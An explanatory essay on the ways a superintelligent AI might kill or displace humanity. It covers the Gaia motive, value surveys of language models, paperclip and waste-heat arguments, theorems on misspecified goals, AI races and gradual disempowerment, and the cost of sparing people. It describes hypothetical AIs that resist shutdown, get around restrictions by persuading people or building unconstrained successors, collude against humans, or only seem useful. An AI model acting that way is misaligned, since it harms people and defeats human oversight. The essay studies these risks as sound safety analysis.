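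Lovelock illustrated the idea with Daisyworld, a simulated planet where black and white daisies keep the temperature steady without trying to. Black daisies absorb heat, so they do well while the planet is cold. As its sun gets hotter, white daisies, which reflect heat, spread and cool the planet.

In his book *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicts that AIs will design their own successors, which he calls cyborgs. An extract, *Gaia's Fever*, argues that if the Earth's average temperature passed 47°C, it would go on heating until it resembled Venus, and not even silicon-based intelligence could cope. The cyborgs would therefore need plants and other organisms to keep the planet cool. Another extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Nautilus, 2020), concludes that humans and machines will not go to war because "Gaia will keep the peace".

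This gives an AI a reason to protect forests and plankton, but not humans. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review in the London Review of Books, says it is "not at all clear" that Gaia needs people to control the climate. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, Lovelock says that humans contribute "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". A superintelligence would hardly need humans for their intelligence. If it needed a healthy biosphere and humans were damaging the biosphere, it would have a reason to stop them, even if it didn't care about nature for its own sake.

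Lovelock says AIs will need the organic world "initially at least", so they might not need plants for long either. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports his suggestion that they could cool the Earth by covering large areas with mirrors, and might later replace plants with electronic equivalents. He says that as the oxygen then runs out, "organic Gaia will probably die". The threat of heat is also remote. The Earth's average temperature is about 15°C, and Lovelock thinks it very unlikely to reach anything like 47°C in the imaginable future. Many scientists also doubt that the Earth regulates itself as reliably as he believed.

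### How language models weigh nature, animals and people

Present language models are not superintelligent, but researchers can test whether they lean towards the values this motive requires. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) gave 31 models 17 questions about the environment from a German survey of 2,552 people. The questions measured concern, such as worry about the conditions we leave to future generations, and beliefs, such as whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living for the environment's sake. On both measures, 19 models scored higher than the average German and only four scored lower. However, 22 of the 31 were within the range that covers about two thirds of the German public, so most were not extreme.

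The models also gave fairly moderate estimates of the cost of carbon emissions. When Kunkel and colleagues asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost and how much economic harm it does, most answers were between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency puts the damage at 300 euros. Models gave greener answers when told to respond as an employee of an environmental group, and usually less green ones when told to respond as an economic liberal. Attitudes that change so easily do not look much like a fixed goal. But the questions were about concern, policy and behaviour, and did not test whether a model would harm people to protect nature.

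Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, examined how models value animals. They used a language model to generate 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important than humans, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. They checked the statements by hand and then showed them to 17 models. The models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. The models were least likely to condemn eating meat, one of the practices that Amodei's imagined AI would kill people for.

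The researchers then gave seven models dilemmas about whom to save. In one set, the models could save only one of two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs. They nearly always chose a single human over as many as 100 animals, and favoured humans more strongly than either adults or children did in earlier studies.

In another set, a human and a chimpanzee were both dying and there was medicine for only one. When the two had equal mental abilities, all seven models were neutral. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five preferred to save it and two stayed neutral. Human participants favoured the human in every case. The models may therefore have saved the people in the boats because people are usually more intelligent than dogs and pigs, not because they are human. This could be bad for us if a superintelligence used the same standard, since it would rank itself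 above us. However, the descriptions drew attention to mental ability, which may have made the models give it more weight.

Neither study found support for killing humans, but neither tested for it directly. Choosing to save a chimpanzee when only one patient can have the medicine is very different from killing a person to help a chimpanzee. The models in the animal study also date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may answer differently. (Some models have become hostile to people in general after narrow training on another subject, but that is not a judgement about nature.)

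Even if a model gives good answers, its values may be shallow. *Beyond the greenwash* points out that a test of behaviour can distinguish models trained to value living things from models without that training, without showing how deep the value goes. The same problem applies to the value that models place on human life. A model that saves one person over 100 pigs in a questionnaire might be firmly committed to people, or it might just have learned which answer people expect.

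## Humans killed as a side effect

A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from people and no objection to how they treat the planet, and still kill them all. It would only need to want something that used up what people live on. This argument assumes less about the AI than the others do, and many of the researchers who expect extinction rely on it most. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the robot uprisings of films and see the danger in indifference instead. Eden's example is the sea mink, which died out although nobody set out to exterminate it. Hunters just wanted the fur. (Each mink's death was a means of getting its fur, but the end of the species was a side effect.)

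### The paperclip maximiser and the line about atoms

The best-known example of an indifferent AI comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagines that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake and give a superintelligence the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The superintelligence turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not say that everyone dies, but nobody could live on a planet made of factories. The paperclips stand for any goal that has no upper limit and nothing to do with people.

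Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms the AI "can use for something else" comes from his chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). The AI he describes can build things molecule by molecule and could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. It would not use robot armies or blackmail. People would survive only if its goal gave it a reason to keep their atoms arranged as people.

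Yudkowsky later joined the two ideas in a list of claims that he put to the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2016) quotes him as saying that a paperclip maximiser could make paperclips out of your atoms, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, meaning that the AI gives up the paperclips it could have made. On his view, an indifferent AI would need a reason to leave people alone.

The newer version of the argument doesn't depend on a company building an AI that wants only paperclips, which is unlikely to happen. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody will choose a superintelligence's goals. Soares explains in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that developers train an AI until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals into its code, and the AI picks up whatever drives happened to produce good behaviour in training.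 Evolution shaped humans in a similar way. A taste for sugar and fat kept our ancestors healthy, but it led people to make foods like Oreos once they could invent their own. Evolution also selected people for having children, but they still invented birth control.

A superintelligence might end up wanting something related to helping people the way birth control is related to reproduction. Whatever it wanted, it could probably get more of it with more sunlight and more computers. Soares thinks that almost no problem such an AI might be working on has healthy, happy people as its best solution. This version of the argument replaces a programmer's blunder with a claim about training, which is less easy to ridicule but also less certain.

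### Living things as material

An indifferent AI could kill people by using them and other living things as material, or by making the Earth unfit to live on while it did something else. The amounts involved are very different in the two cases, though writers often fail to distinguish them.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence might use living things as fuel. The biosphere contains a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other. Space contains far more, but he says the AI can take both, so the biosphere only has to yield more energy than the AI uses to collect it. He adds that even a small boost could be worth having, because an AI that launched its space probes slightly earlier could reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

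Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning glucose releases about 39 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon in it, so 40 is a fair round figure for living matter in general. The total is then

5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 4 × 10⁷ J/kg ≈ 2 × 10²² J.

Burning the whole biosphere would release about as much energy as three days of sunlight deliver to the Earth's surface. The Sun emits that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares gives a rough figure of ten days of sunlight for a square metre of biosphere, though he says he had not checked it for years. His figure is too high as an average over the whole Earth, but it is about right for land, where most living matter is and where the number is between seven and ten days.

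This would not be a trivial amount to an early AI. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the biosphere could supply today's civilisation for about 35 years. However, known reserves of coal, oil and gas hold roughly twice as much energy, and the mines and power stations to use them already exist. Living forests, by contrast, are spread over a huge area and are about half water.

Human bodies would give a superintelligence almost no energy or raw material. They contain about 0.01% of the carbon in living things, and as fuel they would run today's civilisation for about two days. A person contains about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four paperclips. The iron in all eight billion people comes to about 32,000 tonnes, which the world's steelworks produce in around ten minutes.

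If an AI harvested the biosphere, it would probably kill people by taking their food. They would starve once the crops were gone, even if the AI never used the atoms in their bodies.

### Making the Earth unliveable

Christiano argues in the comments under Soares's essay that by-products of rapid industrialisation are much more likely to kill people than the harvesting of biomass, which he calls a rounding error. Heat is the simplest by-product to calculate. Nearly all the energy an AI uses ends up as heat, whatever the use, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

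The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, which comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) takes the fraction from an OpenAI model, and simple geometry confirms it. The Earth reflects about 30% of the light it intercepts and absorbs the other 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. To keep a steady temperature, it has to radiate as much as it absorbs.

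The power that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a planet with more heat to lose has to warm up by the fourth root of the increase. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin, or −18°C, because most of its heat escapes from cold air high above the ground. If *w* is the AI's waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, and the ground warms as much as the air above it, the warming in degrees is

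255 × ((1 + *w*)^¼ − 1).

| Power use compared with today | Doublings from today | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 6 | 1% | 0.6°C |
| 600 times | 9 | 10% | 6°C |
| 6,000 times | 12 to 13 | 100% | 48°C |

These figures are probably too low. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. In most estimates of warming from carbon dioxide, these feedbacks multiply the basic effect by about two and a half. Waste heat equal to 10% of sunlight might therefore warm the Earth by 15 degrees. That would ruin most farming and could kill billions of people, though some might survive near the poles. Waste heat equal to all the sunlight would raise the average temperature from 15°C to at least 63°C, well above the 47°C at which Lovelock thought the Earth would keep heating by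 itself.

At the pace of the past fifty years, human energy use doubles about every forty years, so nine more doublings would take more than three centuries. But if an AI had robots that could build factories, and factories that could build robots, its industry might double every year and reach the 10% level in nine years. The oceans would delay the warming by absorbing some of the heat, but probably not by enough to save people if the industry kept growing.

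The calculation applies to energy that adds heat to the Earth, such as nuclear power or sunlight that satellites collect and beam down. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but an AI that relied on them would run short of land. It could build in deserts first, but it would have no reason to build only there. If the panels turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they would cover an area equal to all the world's cropland after about five doublings of power use. Supplying 600 times today's power would take more than twice the Earth's land area.

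Soares also expects that an AI would enclose the Sun to collect all its light and that the Earth would then freeze, but the freezing is less certain. An AI that used the sunlight for computing would have to release the same amount of energy as heat. If its machines surrounded the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, they would give off that heat as infrared radiation, which could keep the planet warm. But plants cannot grow in infrared light, so people would starve. To use all of the Sun's output, an AI's power use would have to reach today's human level doubled about 44 times. If it grew on Earth first, it would overheat the planet long before then.

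Damage to the habitat matters much more than the use of living things as material. An AI whose waste heat had reached 10% of sunlight would use up the energy in the biosphere in about three weeks, so harvesting living things would gain it little. By the time it produced that much heat, it might have killed most people without trying. The AI would have some reason to limit the heat, since computers work less well when hot. But many chips can run at 80°C, a temperature people could not survive. The AI might also move its industry into space early on, which would keep the Earth cooler.

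### Why an omitted thing goes to an extreme

A more general argument than the heat calculation is that an AI will ruin almost anything people need that its goal leaves out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, writes in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the things it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and not what he wanted.

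Suppose an AI has to divide 100 square kilometres between solar panels and farmland, and its goal depends only on how much computing the panels can power. It will cover all 100 with panels, even if it has nothing against farms, because any farmland would leave it with less computing. This is true even with diminishing returns. If computing grows only with the square root of the panel area, 99 square kilometres give 9.95 units and 100 give 10, so the AI still gains a little by using the last square kilometre for panels.

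*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Russell's statement and adds that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. It mentions a theorem from linear programming, the mathematics of getting the most out of limited resources when every relationship is a straight line. By this theorem, if such a problem has a best solution, at least one lies at a corner of the range of possibilities, where some of the quantities have reached their limits.

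Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, a human cares about *L* features of the world but can tell a robot about only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. The human always prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited and each feature uses some of them. The robot improves the features it knows about as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the human left out will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if one of these features were above its minimum, the robot could do better by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature it knows about, so the state would not be final.

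This need not be a disaster. In one of their examples, a website's designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100, so the best possible result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, and the other two scores cannot fall below zero, it will score about 7 on each of the first two and zero on the others. The total is then about 14 instead of 20.

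Their second theorem covers the worse cases. Let *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow the state of the world *s*, and let *U*(*s*) be its value to the human. The theorem requires that, for every level of value *u*, the set of states with

*C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*

is compact, which here means roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. If this is true, and an omitted feature can fall far enough, the human ends up below any level of value you care to name. This happens whichever features the human chose to mention and however the robot goes about its task. If the condition is false, there are incomplete goals that a robot could pursue to the limit without making things that bad.

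Much of what keeps people alive fits the model. Farmland can fall to zero, and so can the oxygen that Tegmark imagined an AI removing to protect metal. But the model assumes that no feature helps to produce another. That assumption would fail while an AI still depended on human workers, because it would have to feed them even if its goal did not mention food. The theorems also assume that the robot pursues one fixed goal as far as it can, and they do not establish when the disaster would happen.

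### From almost any goal to extinction

The theorems are about value to humans in general. *Extinction Risks from AI* formulates a hypothesis specifically about extinction, which it names after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity. *Extinction Risks from AI* takes no side on whether this is true. It breaks the usual argument into four steps:

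1. People cannot specify what they value perfectly. Ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are very hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An AI with a faulty goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions on what the AI may do will not stop it if it is powerful enough.

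The paper illustrates the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade someone outside the circle to act for it, perhaps by promising to put them in charge of the Earth. It could build a second robot without that order, or rub out the chalk. It could also do something its makers had never thought of, such as finding a trick that works on human minds the way hacking works on computers.

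The fourth step looks weakest for an AI of limited ability, since restrictions do work on some systems. But the hypothesis is about an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, so someone could accept it and still think that no real AI will ever come close to causing extinction. The hypothesis would be more useful if it included an estimate of how much optimisation it takes to kill everyone. The waste-heat figures give a rough answer for one kind of harm. Nine to thirteen doublings is a huge expansion by human standards, but far below the physical limit for an AI that could use the whole Sun.

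*Extinction Risks from AI* also explains why the argument is hard to test. A model need not be realistic in every way, but it must contain whatever the argument depends on. For example, a model with a stationary Moon cannot test the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. To test the four steps, a model must not treat human concerns as ready-made quantities. It must also let the AI take apart nearly everything, and include both an outcome that represents extinction and at least one way around restrictions.

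Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would fail this test because it represents "community well-being" as a number, so it cannot show how hard it is to tell a machine what well-being is. The real world meets all the conditions, but nobody can calculate an AI's best strategy in it. Toy problems that mathematicians can solve exactly leave too much out. To learn by experiment what an extremely powerful AI would do, someone would have to build one, which could kill everyone if the hypothesis were true. The paper concludes that current scientific methods might not reveal the danger even if it is real, but suggests that researchers could divide the question into smaller ones to study separately, such as the effect of waste heat.

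### Goals that would leave people alive

The argument works best for an AI whose goal can never be completed. An AI that can complete its goal might stop while the Earth is still habitable, but having such a goal doesn't necessarily limit the resources it would use. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the example of an AI that might turn all available matter into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Even after finishing its task, an AI could keep using resources to check for mistakes.

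A small penalty for using resources could prevent this. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and each extra data centre halves its remaining doubt. If its only goal is to be right, it always has a reason to build another. Now suppose its goal also penalises each data centre as much as a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The AI would stop after the thirteenth, because the fourteenth would reduce its doubt by less than one in a million. The difficulty is ensuring that a superintelligence really has a goal like this, and that the penalty covers everything it uses.

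A goal that includes human welfare could also keep people alive, if it defines welfare correctly. The LessWrong Wiki describes an AI that tries to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. For that goal, real people would be a waste of material. Soares doubts that a little concern for humans would be enough. He points out that people liked wolves but bred them over many generations into dogs, which suited people better. An AI that liked something about humans might likewise replace them with something it liked more.

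However, an AI needs to share far fewer human values to leave humanity alive than to create a good future. If its goal required keeping eight billion people alive but left out art, freedom and friendship, people might be miserable, but they would not be extinct. Even a small weight can make a difference. If the AI with 100 square kilometres cared about farmland a tenth as much as about panels, with the same diminishing returns, it would leave about one square kilometre for farms, whereas it would leave none if it gave farmland no weight.

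Other remedies change how the AI pursues its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot could leave every omitted feature unchanged, any improvement it made to the others would be a real gain for the human. They admit that this is hard when nobody can list the omitted features. They also consider a human who regularly gives the robot a new goal, each time naming the features that matter most then. This reliably makes the human better off, provided that the robot does not waste resources, does not prevent the changes, and does not transform the world faster than the human can respond, though a superintelligence could easily break the last condition.

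Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, proposes that an AI should try to satisfy human preferences, rather than a fixed objective, while remaining unsure what those preferences are and learning about them from what people say and do. If it did not know whether people cared about the oxygen in the air, it would have a reason to leave the oxygen alone and ask. It would also have a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so would be evidence that it was making a mistake. But if the objective is fixed, Russell thinks, a highly capable machine and an imperfect description of what people want are enough to cause a catastrophe.

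### No fear of shutdown

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would resist any attempt to change its goal, but the argument does not depend on this. Suppose engineers built one that let people switch it off or retrain it. While running, it would still turn farmland into factories to make more paperclips, even if no human could ever threaten it. Proving that AIs have no drive to preserve themselves would therefore remove the motive to kill people because they are a threat, but not the motive to take the farmland they depend on.

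The willing AI would be much less likely to kill everyone, though, because people could stop it if they noticed the danger in time and agreed to act. If its industry doubled every year, then three years before its waste heat reached 10% of sunlight, the heat would have warmed the Earth by less than one degree. People might well accept this in return for what the AI was giving them. If they waited until the heat reached 10% and then argued for another year, it would reach 20%.

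## Extinction through competition among AI systems

A single AI in control of the Earth would lose very little by slowing its growth to keep the planet habitable. If several AIs were competing, any that slowed down could lose much of what it wanted to the others. People might then die out even though none of the AIs aimed to kill them.

Extinction could happen quickly if AIs that had taken over raced or fought one another for things people need to live. It could also happen slowly if companies and governments, each trying to keep up with its rivals, gradually replaced people with AIs until no important institution depended on human welfare.

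### Racing for a larger share

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month. That delay would hardly affect the total resources AIs can eventually obtain, but a lead of even a few days could greatly affect which AI gets them. An AI at war might also seize land or power stations from people because it needed them to win.

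Suppose two AIs are competing for resources worth 100 points, and each also values human survival at 1 point. Each AI can grow carefully, which leaves the Earth habitable, or race, which ruins it. People survive only if both are careful, in which case each AI scores 51 (50 for resources and 1 for human survival). If both race, each scores 50. If only one races, it scores 60 and the other scores 40.

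| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 51, 51 | 40, 60 |
| A races | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both AIs would prefer that both be careful than that both race, but each does better by racing, getting 60 instead of 51 if its rival is careful and 50 instead of 40 if its rival races. So both race and all humans die, although each AI ends up with half of the resources, just as it would have if both had been careful.

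A lone AI with the same values would let people live. If being careful used a billionth of its resources, it would lose a ten-millionth of a point and gain a whole point from human survival. In the race, it would lose 10 points by being careful, a hundred million times as much. An AI would be careful only if it valued human survival at more than 10 points and trusted its rival to be careful too. More competitors make this harder. If ten AIs each had an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them were careful would be only about 35%.

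Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could more easily gain a decisive lead. That AI would then be in the same position as a lone AI.

States could start a similar contest before any AI took over. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that two countries could also misjudge each other's AI capabilities and both expect to win a war. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines leaders who are certain to lose a war unless they give AIs more autonomy, but who see a 10% chance of losing control of their weapons if they do. Such leaders might well accept that risk.

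*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories about "multipolar" worlds, in which more than one power has advanced AI. In one, two countries build systems that answer any attack by destroying the enemy, and a false alarm starts a war. Critch also assumes, without argument, that nobody survives.

### Whether AIs could agree to hold back

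The two AIs in the example would both gain from an agreement to be careful, and they might be able to enforce one. Suppose each could watch the other's factories and catch up within a day if the other began to race. An AI that cheated might then score only 50.5, less than the 51 it gets by staying careful, so neither would have a reason to cheat. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states monitor arms control and make binding commitments. AIs might use the same methods among themselves.

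Hendrycks suggests that AIs could also band together against any AI that tried to dominate the rest, as people do against would-be tyrants. He calls such a group an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective power that keeps the peace. The group could not stop an AI that was stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if its members colluded against humans.

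Peace among AIs would not protect people unless some of the AIs wanted people to live, or needed them. In another of Critch's stories, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid a conflict, they divide the planet into three sectors, and each keeps building in its own. People still die as farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

### Institutions that no longer need people

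The slower process could begin while AIs were still doing what their owners asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies need people to make things and to buy them. If AIs did the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

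Wages might give little warning of this. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AIs take over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies and police forces, whose members can refuse orders. States that live off oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and can use the money to keep elites and the military loyal. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies and had AI police might depend on its citizens even less. Culture has depended on people too, since an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them. AIs could keep spreading such an ideology after it had ruined its followers.

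In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, because companies that refuse fall behind. Automated companies in construction, property, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people goods so cheaply that nobody can prove in court that they do harm. By the time people understand the danger, the companies' facilities are well defended, and people cannot survive without the companies.

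Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the automated companies. Both versions end the same way as the original. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and a different person may take the lead. Shutting down one company would likewise leave the others under the same pressure to automate.

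### Which AIs spread

Competition also affects which kinds of AI become common. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AIs because they differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. He expects selection to favour selfish AIs, by which he means AIs whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. For example, an AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that follows "don't break the law", and may earn its owner more money.

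A small advantage would be enough for the looser rule to spread. Suppose 1% of AIs follow it, and companies copy them 10% more often in each generation. They would make up about half of all AIs after 48 generations and 99% after 96. Ninety-six human generations would take more than two thousand years, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AIs could pass in minutes.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, counts an AI that takes people's jobs as selfish even if it does not know what a human is. This definition is so broad that it covers much that is harmless. The three conditions show that selection will happen, but not that it will favour AIs that endanger people. As long as people choose which AIs to copy, AIs that are useful to people have an advantage. Hendrycks answers that an AI can also spread by only seeming useful, and that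 people will have less say once AIs design their own successors.

### From losing influence to dying out

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could lose all their influence and still live, perhaps even in prosperity. The claim that they would go extinct therefore needs a further argument.

Kulveit and colleagues argue at length that people would lose income and political power. They describe two possible results. In the milder one, people stay rich while AIs direct nearly everything. In the worse one, people cannot meet their basic needs, because AIs might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop making necessities when other products were more profitable. They conclude only that the process "could plausibly lead to human extinction". They leave open what would kill the people who depend least on the economy, such as subsistence farmers. If the AI economy kept growing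 on Earth, its waste heat or pollution could kill them.

Hendrycks is even less definite. He warns that humans would become a "second-class species", but also that AIs could outcompete them and "be what survives".

In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimates about a 35% chance that humanity dies out after losing control of one of the first very capable AIs. He sees another 50% chance of extinction through what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which automated industries come to sustain an economy without people. In that case, he expects the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050 from pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three.

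His main reason is that 1–10% of people would tolerate the process and gain power from it until they died too. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. This would explain why some people might not resist, but it is much weaker evidence that they would overcome everyone else.

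A commenter on Critch's essay questions whether the economy would be the cause of death, since the technology needed to run it without people could probably kill them sooner in some other way. Critch agrees about the next ten years, but his forecast runs to 2050.

### Whether property would protect people

People who lost their jobs might live on what they owned. If the economy grew a thousandfold while their share of its income fell to 1%, they would be ten times as rich as today. But if AI companies' demand for land made food a thousand times as expensive, people who now spend a tenth of their income on food could spend all of their new income on it and still buy only a tenth of what they eat today. Owning a farm would be safer than owning shares, because the owner could refuse to sell, but only while someone enforced the owner's rights.

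Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who say people might become too weak to preserve those rights. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The example is partly reassuring, since the aristocrats did not starve. The Indigenous peoples of North America, who lost most of their land despite signing treaties, are a more worrying precedent.

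*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. It suggests that preventing disaster would largely mean meeting people's needs, as a government could do by taxing AI companies and feeding everyone. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

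### Whether owners and voters would react

The owners of automated companies might let them make the Earth unliveable, even though the owners need to live there too. A company could automate as fully as its rivals with an AI that did what its shareholders wanted. But each owner would receive the profits of one company and suffer only a small part of the damage it did, so they could all end up worse off, like the two AIs in the race. People usually solve such problems with laws, but in one version of Critch's story, countries with strict rules fall behind those with looser ones, and most of the strict countries then loosen theirs.

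Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". In their account, feedback only makes matters worse, but people have often resisted new technologies and changed their course. People also act on what they expect. If customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money before it does, and opposition to AI could likewise begin long before AIs had replaced everyone. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, which might slow the process, reverse it or send it in a new direction.

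Another comment under Critch's 2024 essay points out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. On this view, the hard part would be agreeing that extinction was coming and on what to do about it, and AI could help with both.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would lose the means to resist along with their jobs. A strike cannot hurt a company that has no human workers, and AI police might stop a protest before it began. Critch adds that people might not want to resist. In one of his stories, automated organisations give homeowners cars, yachts and new houses to discourage them from supporting regulation.

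Much therefore depends on when people react. They have the most power while companies and governments still need them, but that is also when the least harm is visible. Critch wants to use that time to build up industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that those industries have the money and influence to defend human interests. He has said this couldn't last if people had no power to enforce it, so they must keep some power over the economy. He gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving.

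### What happens to the idea of a motive

Each AI in the race has a motive to act in a way that kills people, because it wants a larger share of the resources. But that motive does not fully explain the deaths, because the same AI would spare people if it had no rival. In the slower process, there may be no such motive. An AI that replaces an accountant or buys a field kills nobody, and people die only from the combined effect of millions of such actions. Selection can explain why selfish AIs are common without any AI wanting to spread, just as evolution explains why cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests.

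Critch says one can blame this kind of extinction on the many AIs and people who took part, or on the competitive pressure they were under. He thinks both descriptions are correct, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. One is to give every AI a strong enough preference against human extinction, which in the two-player example would mean raising the value of human survival above 10 points. This would have to work on both AIs, because one AI racing would be enough to ruin the Earth. The other remedy is to reduce the competition, which in the example would mean cutting the gain from racing below 1.

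## The case that a superintelligence would let people live

An AI that had taken over the world and had no serious rival could keep humanity alive while giving up very little. Several researchers who think a takeover is a real danger therefore doubt that the AI would kill everyone. Their argument requires the AI to have some reason to spare people, but a very weak reason could be enough.

### What sparing people would cost

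Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. Most of what it would lose by sparing them comes from a delay of about a month while it keeps the Earth liveable. He thinks the delay would be only hours or days if AI develops as fast as Soares and Yudkowsky expect.

A month costs so little because the AI loses only the few galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach in the meantime. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years, and each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of reachable space that the AI loses is about

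3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year,

or 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for a month. That is 15 trillionths, which is within Christiano's range.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt also estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI could use even less if it preserved less of the human world. It might boil the oceans but keep people in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run them as computer programs, called uploads, for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. Letting people keep a whole star afterward would add almost nothing to the total, because the AI would have so many others.

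An impatient AI would lose much more by waiting. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its plan by almost 1%, hundreds of millions of times as much as a patient AI would lose. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.

### Why a tiny cost settles nothing by itself

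In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with machines to collect its light. If it left a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the light it could collect. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't give you the money, because doing so isn't one of his goals.

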